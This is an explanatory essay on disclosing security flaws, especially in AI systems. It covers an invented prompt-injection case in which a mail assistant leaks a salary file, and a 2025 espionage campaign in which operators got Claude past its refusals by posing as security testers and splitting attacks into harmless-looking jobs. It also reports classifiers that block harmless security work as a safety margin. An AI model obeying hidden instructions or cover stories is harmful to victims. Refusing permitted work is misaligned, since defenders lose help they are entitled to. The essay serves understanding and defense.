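# Ethical hackers, dual-use security skills and the disclosure of flaws in AI systems

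## How security flaws are found, reported and made public

Ethical hackers look for security flaws in computer systems, with permission or in good faith, so that someone can fix them, while criminals and spies look for the same flaws to exploit them. Both groups read the same code and use much the same tools, so security people call their skills dual-use, meaning that they serve attack and defense equally well. Ethical hackers differ mostly in whom they tell about a flaw and when. The customs for disclosing flaws developed around ordinary software. Companies now apply them to chatbots and other AI systems, though the customs fit only partly. AI models have also started to find large numbers of flaws in ordinary software.

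*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a vulnerability as a condition or behavior that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For AI systems, people often need the wider word "flaw", which also covers unsafe or unwanted behavior that violates no security policy. One example, from Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, is bad mental health advice.

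### One flaw from discovery to publication

Clerk is an invented product that companies install on their own servers to read incoming mail, answer routine messages and look up files in company storage. A tester with a trial copy sends it a message containing a hidden instruction, which Clerk follows. It fetches a salary file that the sender had no right to open and includes the figures in its reply. The tester has found a vulnerability, and her test message is already a crude exploit. She uses a trial copy with made-up salaries to avoid harming anyone, and because laws against unauthorized access can apply to people who test other people's systems without permission.

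Her report goes to the vendor, the company that makes Clerk. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which governs OpenAI's reports to other companies, is a fair guide to what a report should contain: a summary of the impact, the affected versions, and steps to reproduce the problem or, where possible, a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the weakness is real). A model's output varies from run to run, so Clerk may follow the hidden line in one attempt but not the next. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about model output state how often the bad result appears. The tester writes that it appeared in 14 of 20 attempts.

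Five cybersecurity authorities warned in July 2026 that reports of security flaws sent through general customer support may get overlooked, undervalued or accidentally disclosed, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. If the vendor never answers, the tester can turn to a coordinator, an outside body such as CERT/CC that helps to reach vendors and coordinates their responses when a flaw affects several of them. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the AI company Anthropic's policy for reporting flaws its Claude models find in other people's software, sets the wait before this step at 15 days without a reply, starting with reports made in January 2027.

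Clerk's vendor does answer. An analyst there repeats the test, confirms the result and decides how urgent the flaw is. Vendors commonly express severity as a CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws that Claude found lists a 9.1 for a flaw that let someone without an account read the database behind the publishing program Ghost. A flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let an attacker skip the login and act as administrator scored 9.8.

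The programmers find the cause in an afternoon. Clerk's file lookup never checked whether the person making a request was allowed to open the file. The programmers add the check, but testing the change takes several more weeks. Meanwhile, the tester and the vendor observe an embargo, an agreement among those told early to say nothing about the flaw until a set date. CERT/CC's guide warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties are told and as the secrecy lasts longer.

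On the agreed day, the vendor ships the update with an advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability and tells customers what to do. The advisory includes a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public identifier for that vulnerability, which customers' security tools use to track it. Google (2015) said that the first public mention of a vulnerability should include its CVE, to avoid confusion. The tester then publishes her own account, perhaps some weeks later to give customers time to install the update. This arrangement, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline, is called coordinated disclosure.

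If Clerk had run on the vendor's own computers, every customer would have received the fix at once without doing anything. That is safer, but it removes a practical reason to tell customers about the flaw. Vendors use their own criteria to decide when a flaw fixed this way gets a CVE.

In practice, any of these steps may not happen. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read and reuse) and knew that 629 had been fixed. The findings had led to 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, with some findings counted in both. Some maintainers, the people who look after a project's code, shipped a fix without publishing an advisory. Other reports have not yet led to a fix or an advisory because both take time, and some will turn out to be false alarms, since 3,225 were sent without an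 independent check. Still, someone who reads only advisories sees a small part of what finders have reported. The CVE numbering system has problems too. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, described a plan by the US cybersecurity agency CISA to improve the quality of CVE records as their number surges, and reported that outside experts were skeptical of it.

### Three layers of an AI product

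Clerk's flaw required two weaknesses. The model obeyed a stranger, and the program around the model let it open a file on the stranger's behalf. Most AI products also put a model inside a larger program. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes them as one or more models integrated into many layers of traditional software, and adds that attackers go for the weakest link, whether or not it counts as AI.

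The model is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces an output. The best-known flaw at this layer is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give answers its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across many questions. Models can also reveal pieces of their training data, and an attacker who plants material in that data can shape what the model later does.

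The application is the code around the model that controls what text the model receives, which tools it may use and whose permissions those tools carry. Clerk's missing check belongs in this layer. The layer below consists of the servers, storage, login system and borrowed software libraries, which have the same flaws as in any other product, such as memory errors and logins that an attacker can skip. An attacker may gain more than usual from this layer, because it can include the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the data used to train it.

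In prompt injection, the attack in the Clerk example, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The attack belongs to both of the first two layers. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* emphasizes what developers do. They join their own instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt, then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. On that account, the weakness is in the model, and the application determines how much damage it can do.

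### Why some flaws have no patch

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece because many experienced security people assume that prompt injection works like SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, the attacker types a command into an ordinary field on a web page, and a poorly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database can never treat the text as a command.

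A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and the stranger's message. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking outside material as data. Blocking known phrases helps less, since an attacker can always reword the order. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely did, and suggests that designers think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can trick into misusing its authority. The sensible response is to limit that authority. A simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is that a model reading something from a party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule,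 Clerk could not have opened the salary file while reading a stranger's mail. The vendor's patch had a similar effect, but it didn't make the model less likely to obey hidden lines, and the next hidden line may get Clerk to write an absurd reply.

Jailbreaks are hard to repair for a related reason. A model's refusals come mostly from its training, so there is no single faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. Further training against one wording can leave other wordings that still work. Sinha and colleagues compare ordinary vulnerabilities, which often need only small code changes, with an older problem in AI, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. More than a decade of study has brought little progress on that problem.

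Some flaws outside AI have no general patch either. For Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, the industry closes off specific exploits and makes attacks harder. Sinha and colleagues would handle AI flaws in much the same way, treating the unpatchable weakness as a class and each particular attack as a separate vulnerability. A vendor could then honestly mark a report as fixed even though the class of weakness remains.

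Once customers have installed Clerk's update, an article about the missing check describes a flaw that attackers can no longer exploit. But a jailbreak may never be fully fixed, so an article about it could still help attackers. The same jailbreak often works on other companies' models too, as Longpre and Appel note, so a report about one product can expose several others. And if a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, later fixes don't reach the copies people already have.

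### Publish, coordinate or keep quiet

People who find flaws have long disagreed about what to do with them. Some favor full disclosure, which means publishing every detail to everyone at once. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) states the best argument for it: attackers may already be using the flaw, so users need to know now to protect themselves, and public knowledge pushes the vendor to hurry. A reader commented on the post that early notice protects only a small share of computers, those whose administrators hear the news, understand it and can change their settings without testing first. That objection seems right for home users, who can do very little with a warning alone.

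The argument for coordinating with the vendor is that users are safer if a patch exists before attackers learn the details. The argument is strong as long as the vendor works on the patch. Google complained in the same post that vendors were citing "responsible" disclosure to delay fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while other people found and used the same flaws.

Keeping a flaw private makes most sense where no remedy exists. CERT/CC observes that publicizing a problem without offering a specific course of action can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. For a jailbreak, that could take a very long time. OpenAI's policy for flaws in other companies' software favors privacy. It sets no firm publication timeline, and OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing, though it reserves the right to go ahead if, for example, someone is already exploiting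 the flaw or the vendor fails to act. The risk of keeping a flaw private is independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds the same flaw separately. Privacy protects users only until an attacker does so, and users have no way of knowing when that happens.

A finder can also announce that a flaw exists without explaining how it works. In 2025, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, began announcing each report within a week of sending it to the vendor, without technical details. Project Zero (2019, since updated) argues that all complex software contains vulnerabilities, so learning that one exists gives an attacker little help. For jailbreaks, this looks like a better default than publishing everything or nothing.

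### Where the 90 days came from

Disclosure deadlines began as a response to slow vendors. According to Project Zero, Google's researchers had for over a decade let vendors decide when to disclose flaws, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. In 2010 Google proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. Project Zero later settled on 90 days, and in February 2015 Google extended that deadline to all its researchers. Other organizations already had deadlines: 45 days at CERT, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at ZDI, a program that handles reports from outside researchers. Google did not arrive at 90 days by calculation, and described its choice as "middle-of-the-road".

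Vendors mostly met Project Zero's deadline. Of the 2,131 vulnerabilities that Project Zero had counted under the deadline by July 2025, it published 95 before users had a patch. One vendor's response times improved by 40 percent over seven years. These are Google's own figures, with no comparison group, and Project Zero concedes that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. The deadline clearly sped up fixes for Project Zero's findings, but its effect on fixes for flaws reported by others is harder to tell.

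Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws when the deadline passed by arguing that a typical report describes only one part of a full attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find flaws without help. That defense depends on exploits taking a lot of work to write, and AI has greatly reduced that work. On November 13, 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The team was finding several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers with the same tools would probably find many of them too. The schedule was gradual because vendors had warned that an immediate cut would expose users to flaws nobody had had time to fix.

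Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaced the company's 90-day deadline with 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for reports made from January 1, 2027. Anthropic's reasoning is similar, since it also sees more rediscovery, but the two policies differ in two ways. Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for deadlines, because a flaw's severity doesn't affect whether attackers will find it. Project Zero has also stopped waiting 30 days after a fix to publish the details, reasoning that attackers can now work out a flaw from the patch almost at once. Anthropic still generally waits 30 days, to give users time to install the patch. If Silvanovich is right about the speed of attackers, that wait protects few people and deprives defenders of details they could use. Neither company gave a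 figure for how often rediscovery happens.

### What a bug bounty adds

Many AI companies receive reports of flaws through nothing more than an email address. Longpre and Appel consider that too little, because it gives finders no good way to report anonymously and follow the repair, and doesn't help the vendor sort the reports. A bug bounty program pays outsiders to report flaws within a stated scope, which tells them which products and kinds of flaw the vendor wants to hear about. The payment is a lawful reward for work they might otherwise skip or sell elsewhere. Many programs run on dedicated platforms, and some add a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith testers who follow the rules.

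Longpre and Appel found that AI developers often limit their bounties to security flaws, which excludes a chatbot's dangerous advice. Bounty terms can also determine who controls publication. In its bounty rules, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until the company gives written permission. A finder who sets a 90-day deadline can publish over the vendor's objection, but under terms like Anthropic's, Clerk's tester would have to wait for the vendor's written permission.

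## Attackers who posed as security testers, and defenders who turned to crime

In a penetration test, a company pays people to break into its systems and explain how they did it. Suppose a company using Clerk, the invented mail assistant, orders one in the same week that a criminal gang targets the company. The testers and the gang would do the same things for most of that week.

### The steps of a test and of an attack

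Both groups begin by listing which of the target's machines can be reached from the internet, what programs run on them and where staff log in. Then they look for a weakness, such as an outdated program, a reused password or a missing permission check like Clerk's.

Next, the testers have to prove that the weakness is real. Scanning programs raise many false alarms, and the client's programmers will reasonably want evidence before they drop other work, so the testers run an exploit and get in. The gang does the same because it can't steal much from outside. Both groups then collect passwords and digital keys from the first machine and try them on others until they reach something valuable, such as the payroll database. Security people call this lateral movement.

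The testers have the company's permission, normally in writing and for particular systems and dates. To show that they reached the payroll database, they might open only one record, whereas the gang copies everything, may lock the company out of its own files and probably leaves itself a way back in. Afterwards the testers give their notes to the company so it can fix the flaws, while the gang uses its notes for extortion or sells them.

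Someone watching only the keystrokes would struggle to tell testers from criminals until quite late, because a permitted scan looks identical to a forbidden one and the gang's lack of restraint doesn't show until it has reached the payroll. Companies that sell AI models are in roughly the same position, since users can lie when a model asks who they are and what they are authorized to do. Anthropic lists penetration testing, exploit development and lateral movement as work that has a high potential for harm but that security professionals do every day. It concludes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorization.

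### Spies with a cover story

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs programs, to break into other organizations' networks. The main public account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

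The operators got Claude to help by telling it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They had also built a program that divided each attack into small jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the copies weren't given the wider plan.

From there the campaign followed the steps of a penetration test, mostly with freely available testing tools. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours surveying a target, finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The campaign differed from a test in what the group did once it had access. In another sequence, Claude copied account details from a database and created a hidden account for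 later use, and Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying to attacking, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that the campaign would otherwise have taken about ten people, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. But he also said that the hardest part was building the program that ran the attacks, and humans did that. Anthropic's estimate appears to leave this work out. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

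Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, told Congress in December 2025 that the company's automated monitoring flagged the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, and that human investigators then took over (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). During the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also shared technical traces of the attacks with other AI companies. The public learned of the campaign about two months after its detection, but did not learn the victims' names.

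Several security experts thought the public report left out what defenders most needed. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check their own networks for the same intruders. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic was sharing indicators privately with organizations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but pointed out that readers still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up, how often humans had stepped in or how reliable the results were. The researcher Daniel Card called the whole thing a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

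Beaumont's complaint about the missing indicators seems the strongest of these. Easterly's requests included the prompts, which Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold, because a cover story that has worked on a model once could help the next attacker. That reason doesn't apply to the indicators. The group already knew that Anthropic had caught it, since it had lost its accounts. Without the indicators, any organization outside Anthropic's agreements had to trust that Anthropic had found every victim.

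### Defenders who ran ransomware attacks

Unlike the spies, who only pretended to be defenders, Ryan Goldberg, Kevin Martin and Angelo Martino did work in security. At the time of their crimes in 2023, Goldberg managed incident response (dealing with break-ins) at the security company Sygnia, and Martin was a ransomware negotiator at DigitalMint, according to CyberScoop. Martino also worked at DigitalMint, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

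Ransomware is a program that encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand money to unlock it. They often also steal a copy and threaten to publish it. A negotiator like Martin bargains with the criminals on the victim's behalf. The three men used a strain called BlackCat, or ALPHV, whose developers let other criminals use it in return for a share of each ransom.

In October 2025, a federal grand jury in the Southern District of Florida indicted Goldberg and Martin on three counts: conspiracy to interfere with commerce by extortion, the extortion itself, and intentional damage to a protected computer (*United States of America vs. Ryan Clifford Goldberg and Kevin Tyler Martin*, 2025). The first two counts each carry up to 20 years in prison, and the third carries up to 10. The grand jury listed five victims. The men demanded about $10 million from a medical device company in Tampa,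 $5 million from a doctor's office, $1 million from an engineering company and $300,000 from a drone manufacturer, and they also attacked a pharmaceutical company. The only payment listed in the indictment is about $1.27 million from the medical device company.

Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty to the conspiracy count in December 2025, and a judge sentenced them to four years each at the end of April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. BlackCat's administrators were to get 20 percent of any ransom. The three men split the rest of the one ransom paid, which works out at about $340,000 each. An official said they had also caused a leak of patient data from the doctor's office.

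Prosecutors charged Martino separately, and he pleaded guilty in April 2026 to the same kind of conspiracy. While negotiating for five ransomware victims, he secretly gave BlackCat's operators the victims' insurance limits and negotiating positions, and the operators paid him for this, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Working as a Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. In July 2026 a judge sentenced him to 70 months. Investigators had by then seized $10 million of his assets, including a food truck and a luxury fishing boat, according to the department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

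When the first charges became public, DigitalMint told the press that the attacks had taken place outside its systems and that the men had not accessed client data to carry them out, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Experts Charged with Launching BlackCat Ransomware Attacks* (2025). This may well be true of the five attacks in the indictment. Martino's plea five months later, however, concerned his own clients' secrets, though the Justice Department said he had passed them on without his employer's knowledge.

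Justice Department officials stressed the men's technical skill, but the court documents make it hard to judge how much it mattered. BlackCat supplied the ransomware, and the indictment doesn't describe how the men got into the networks. Knowing what victims could afford was probably worth more to Martino than technical skill. His share of the one ransom was much smaller than the $10 million that investigators seized, which suggests that selling clients' secrets paid much better than attacking strangers.

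Anyone can read the dates, demands and charges because the case went through the courts, whereas Anthropic decided how much the public would see of the espionage case.

### How AI companies try to tell the two apart

At the December 2025 hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged instantly, because the person asking might have bad motives. Flagging such requests might have stopped the spies sooner, but it would also flag nearly every honest security team, since they make the same request all the time.

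AI companies refuse some requests on their content alone. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and block dangerous uses. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted security work into four categories. The classifiers aim to block the worst, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, and to allow routine work, such as fixing known flaws and reading logs. Penetration testing and exploit development fall in between, in a category called "high-risk dual use", which Anthropic decided to block as well until it had better ways to limit such work to "known good actors". It also deliberately blocks many requests in a lower-risk category as a safety margin, stopping some harmless work so that fewer dangerous requests get through.

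Account monitoring can detect an attack whose separate steps look harmless, because it tracks behavior over time. It detected the 2025 campaign even though the operators spread their work over many accounts. But it usually detects an attack only after it has started, and a company can monitor only its own models. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group had used an American model because American technology was the most advanced, and that this was why Anthropic could catch it. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, Anthropic could not have seen what it was doing.

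With identity-checked access, a company finds out who is asking before it relaxes its refusals. OpenAI launched its program in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October 2026:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie.
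- **Red Team Access** adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development. Only organizations can apply. They must show evidence of their security work and state that they run background checks.
- **Specialized Access** is for testing systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, its earlier program for selected defenders, move to this level without a new review for current models, as Anthropic explained in an earlier version of the program's page.

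Extortion and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic also keeps most participants' data so that it can watch for misuse.

OpenAI has two levels of access, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced, authorized security testing. Only organizations can apply for Red. Under OpenAI's policy, a dual-use activity counts as abuse if the user intends harm, has no authorization or exceeds it. Individuals also need a physical security key to sign in, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. This makes it harder for an attacker to take over a verified account.

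Checks like these would have made the spies' cover story much harder to set up. The spies would have needed to produce a convincing security firm, with a registration number and evidence of past work, or take over an account that already had approval. The checks would probably have done little about Goldberg, Martin and Martino, who had real names, real employers and suitable jobs. DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

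Anthropic can check a passport or a company register, but verification is weaker on whether applicants have permission to test a system, because Anthropic relies largely on their word. A company's own testing team, for example, confirms to Anthropic that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. If a verified person turns to crime, Anthropic has to rely on its monitoring and on the refusals that still apply to verified users. Still, an attacker who has handed over a passport is much easier to find, which may deter some people.

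### Do refusals hurt defenders more than attackers?

Some security people think that refusals punish the wrong side, because an honest tester who describes the job plainly and asks for an exploit gets blocked, while an attacker lies, splits the job into harmless pieces and opens new accounts, or switches to a model with weaker safeguards. Dan Tentler, who founded the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", and asked in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* why the models would comply so readily with them. If Anthropic's account is right, the attackers lied well and hid the purpose of each job, which lends some support to the complaint about refusals.

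PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code was blocking security researchers in the middle of their work. Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit development sessions and got the same error each time. Even a simple follow-up message could fail if something earlier in the conversation had triggered the block, so researchers had to start over. One of them called it "absolutely obnoxious".

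Honest users can now get past the block by proving who they are. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described getting approval a few days after applying. A researcher writing in AppSec Santa (2026) was approved within three hours and thought the original block had been right. A defender usually has to go through this process only once, though some blocks continue after approval. An attacker has to keep up the deception in every session and can lose the accounts at any moment. Although the 2025 group built its own software and hid its connections behind a private network, Anthropic shut it out within weeks.

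Anthropic's stated aim addresses the objection that attackers can switch models. It says it wants to block Fable 5 only from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Attackers who switch should then get less help with the hardest work, while defenders can still use Fable 5 to look for flaws that any good model would spot. In practice, the safety margin blocks some of that ordinary work too. The benefit also shrinks as other models catch up, so Anthropic would have to keep loosening the block, or it would mainly hinder the people who obey it.

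The complaint is persuasive against refusals with no route to approval, but much weaker where approval comes quickly, which it doesn't for everyone. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has made Red Team reviews take longer. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and told the owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

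Independent researchers have the most to complain about. AppSec Santa inferred from early approvals that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to a specific organization, which a newcomer may not have. Even a well-known independent researcher can't apply for Red Team Access alone. A bug bounty hunter can therefore get approval to confirm a vulnerability with Claude, but needs an organization's backing to get approval to develop an exploit.

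## Giving defenders a head start with Project Glasswing and the PHP flaws of 2026

People take years to become good at breaking into computers, and each can work on only one target at a time. A company that runs an AI model with similar skills can start thousands of copies in an afternoon or switch them off, and it can choose who gets to use them first. That control lasts until another developer builds an equally good model, or until someone releases or steals the model's weights, because the company can't take back the copies.

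AI companies have used this control to try to give defenders a head start, through either early access to a model or early notice of a particular flaw that a model helped to find. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered early access. Two flaws in the programming language PHP, which became public in October 2026, were a hard test of early notice.

### Microsoft's race to May 31

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. The project gave selected makers of widely used software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found vulnerabilities at an unprecedented rate, so they could fix their products before criminals and hostile governments had similar tools. ProPublica viewed a recording of an internal Microsoft meeting in mid-May and gave a detailed account of how this went inside the company.

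About 50 full-time Microsoft employees had access to Mythos. In April, Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for managing and sharing documents, and in early May it found more. Hans Andersen, an engineering manager, told staff that they had roughly two weeks left to find as much as they could. Microsoft was treating May 31 as "the day when the rest of the world will have caught up".

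Repairs went more slowly. The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical bugs first, start on the important ones in August and then move to about 300 moderate ones. Mythos had also helped find hundreds of critical or important bugs in other popular products, including Microsoft 365, Teams and Copilot, and most had no patch by mid-May. One engineer asked whether adversaries would have Microsoft's bugs on June 2 if the model came out on June 1, and colleagues said yes. Another was reassured that attackers lacked the source code, but colleagues pointed out that parts of it had leaked over the years.

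The engineers needed Mythos mainly for the search, so it made sense to keep looking for bugs while they had the advantage, even with so many still open, and repair them afterwards. Microsoft's knowing about a bug also doesn't make it more dangerous to customers, provided nobody steals the list. The plan's weakness was that it left months of repairs until after Microsoft expected attackers to catch up.

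Microsoft did speed up its public patching. It fixed more than 200 bugs in June, which experts called a record, and more than 600 on July 14. Dustin Childs, who leads the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty program, counted only seven low- or moderate-severity bugs in the July release, and hackers were already exploiting one of them. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that Microsoft may be underrating such bugs, because an attacker can chain four minor ones into a serious attack. Microsoft replied that it has long considered chaining when it assesses risk. Nguyen wants companies to develop and test patches for bugs of every severity. That would take many more engineers, and former employees say Microsoft has been reluctant to move its best engineers from new products to fixing bugs.

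Microsoft declined to say how many bugs it had fixed since the meeting. It is also unclear whether attackers have used any particular bug that Mythos found.

The security company VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, known fixes make up about 4 percent of the reports. Anthropic's own figure in early November was 629 fixes out of a nearly identical total, or about 12 percent. The gap may come from different dates or different definitions of a fix. Running more copies of a model can multiply reports within days, but a fix still depends on someone who knows the program well enough to change it without breaking it, so neither percentage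 measures neglect.

### A weakness that PHP's maintainers had noticed in 2024

PHP runs on web servers and powers about 70 percent of the world's websites, according to *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), the security company Wiz's account of two critical vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, concern how PHP handles a request that fails, for example because it runs out of memory. Data could be left in the server's memory, and PHP might later treat it as valid. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use this to run commands on the server without logging in. Even a site with no flaws in its own code could be at risk, because the error was in PHP itself.

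The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the history back to 2024, when the company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside security audit in years. While fixing an issue Quarkslab had found, a developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem behind one of the two vulnerabilities. People on the security team thought an attacker might be able to exploit it, but nobody found a way.

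The team drafted several repairs, but each risked breaking older programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes on many extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of the developers, called the delay "a structural failure", and the security team is now moving toward majority decisions.

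*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports this history, and its headline is accurate for one of the two vulnerabilities. The maintainers knew about the weakness but put other problems first because they did not know it let a stranger take over a server. Still, the consensus rule was a poor way to handle a hard choice, and the team faced no outside pressure to choose. An outside finder could have set a 90-day deadline, but the finder in 2024 was one of PHP's own developers, so no deadline applied.

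Tzadik and colleagues say that building a working attack was close to the limit of what human researchers could practically do, and that AI models made it much easier. If so, maintainers can no longer safely put off fixing a flaw just because nobody has shown how to exploit it.

### From private notice to emergency patch

According to Krazit (2026), *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, the search that produced a working attack was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted security models. All times below are in UTC.

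- **July 30:** The security firm Calif began to audit PHP under the program.
- **August 1:** Calif dates its discovery to this day, in Calif's *php2shell*, when it had the first pieces of an attack.
- **August 11:** Calif reported to PHP's maintainers that a stranger could take over a server. OpenAI reported the same root cause on the same day.
- **August 24:** Wiz reported further ways to attack. OpenAI sent more on September 18.
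- **October 16:** One of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made builds of software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the flaw itself that night and received the full details the next day. This is its chief executive's account, as told by Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*.
- **October 20, about 15:00:** The two CVE numbers began to circulate on forums and social media, with a wrong severity score and release time but no technical details, according to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*. PHP moved its release from October 22 to October 21.
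- **October 20, about 20:00:** Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
- **October 21, 07:41:** Chainguard published builds that contained the fix.
- **October 21, 13:40:** PHP released the patch. The time comes from a European Union cybersecurity agency statement in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).
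- **October 24 and 25:** Researchers found evidence of the first attacks known to have succeeded.
- **November 19:** PHP patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, including one left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported.

The patch came 71 days after Calif's report, even though the repair had become the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. Volker Dusch, who helped coordinate the response, explained some of the reasons to Barnes (2026) in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. The same error could occur in many places in PHP's code, and the developers had to find them all. In addition, the PHP project publishes only source code, while most people install PHP from a distributor such as Debian or Red Hat, and each distributor has to prepare its own version of a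 fix. The team helped adapt the patch for older versions that PHP no longer supports, and worked with firewall companies on rules to protect sites that would update late.

A repair that took this long would miss both of the new deadlines due to take effect in early 2027, Project Zero's 60 days and Anthropic's 30 days for critical flaws. The November release also suggests that 71 days was barely enough. A finder who published after 30 days would have put a large part of the web at risk to punish a delay that had mostly ended by then.

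### Chainguard's early release

The embargo let distributors prepare their builds so that users could update as soon as the flaws became public. Chainguard published its builds six hours early, which protected anyone who installed them but also gave attackers the fix to study while everyone else waited for theirs.

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, gave three reasons. His company had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort. A lot of information about the coming fixes was already public. And on the night of October 20, he said, other security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed seeing exploits in the wild, and the usual guidelines allow an early release in that case.

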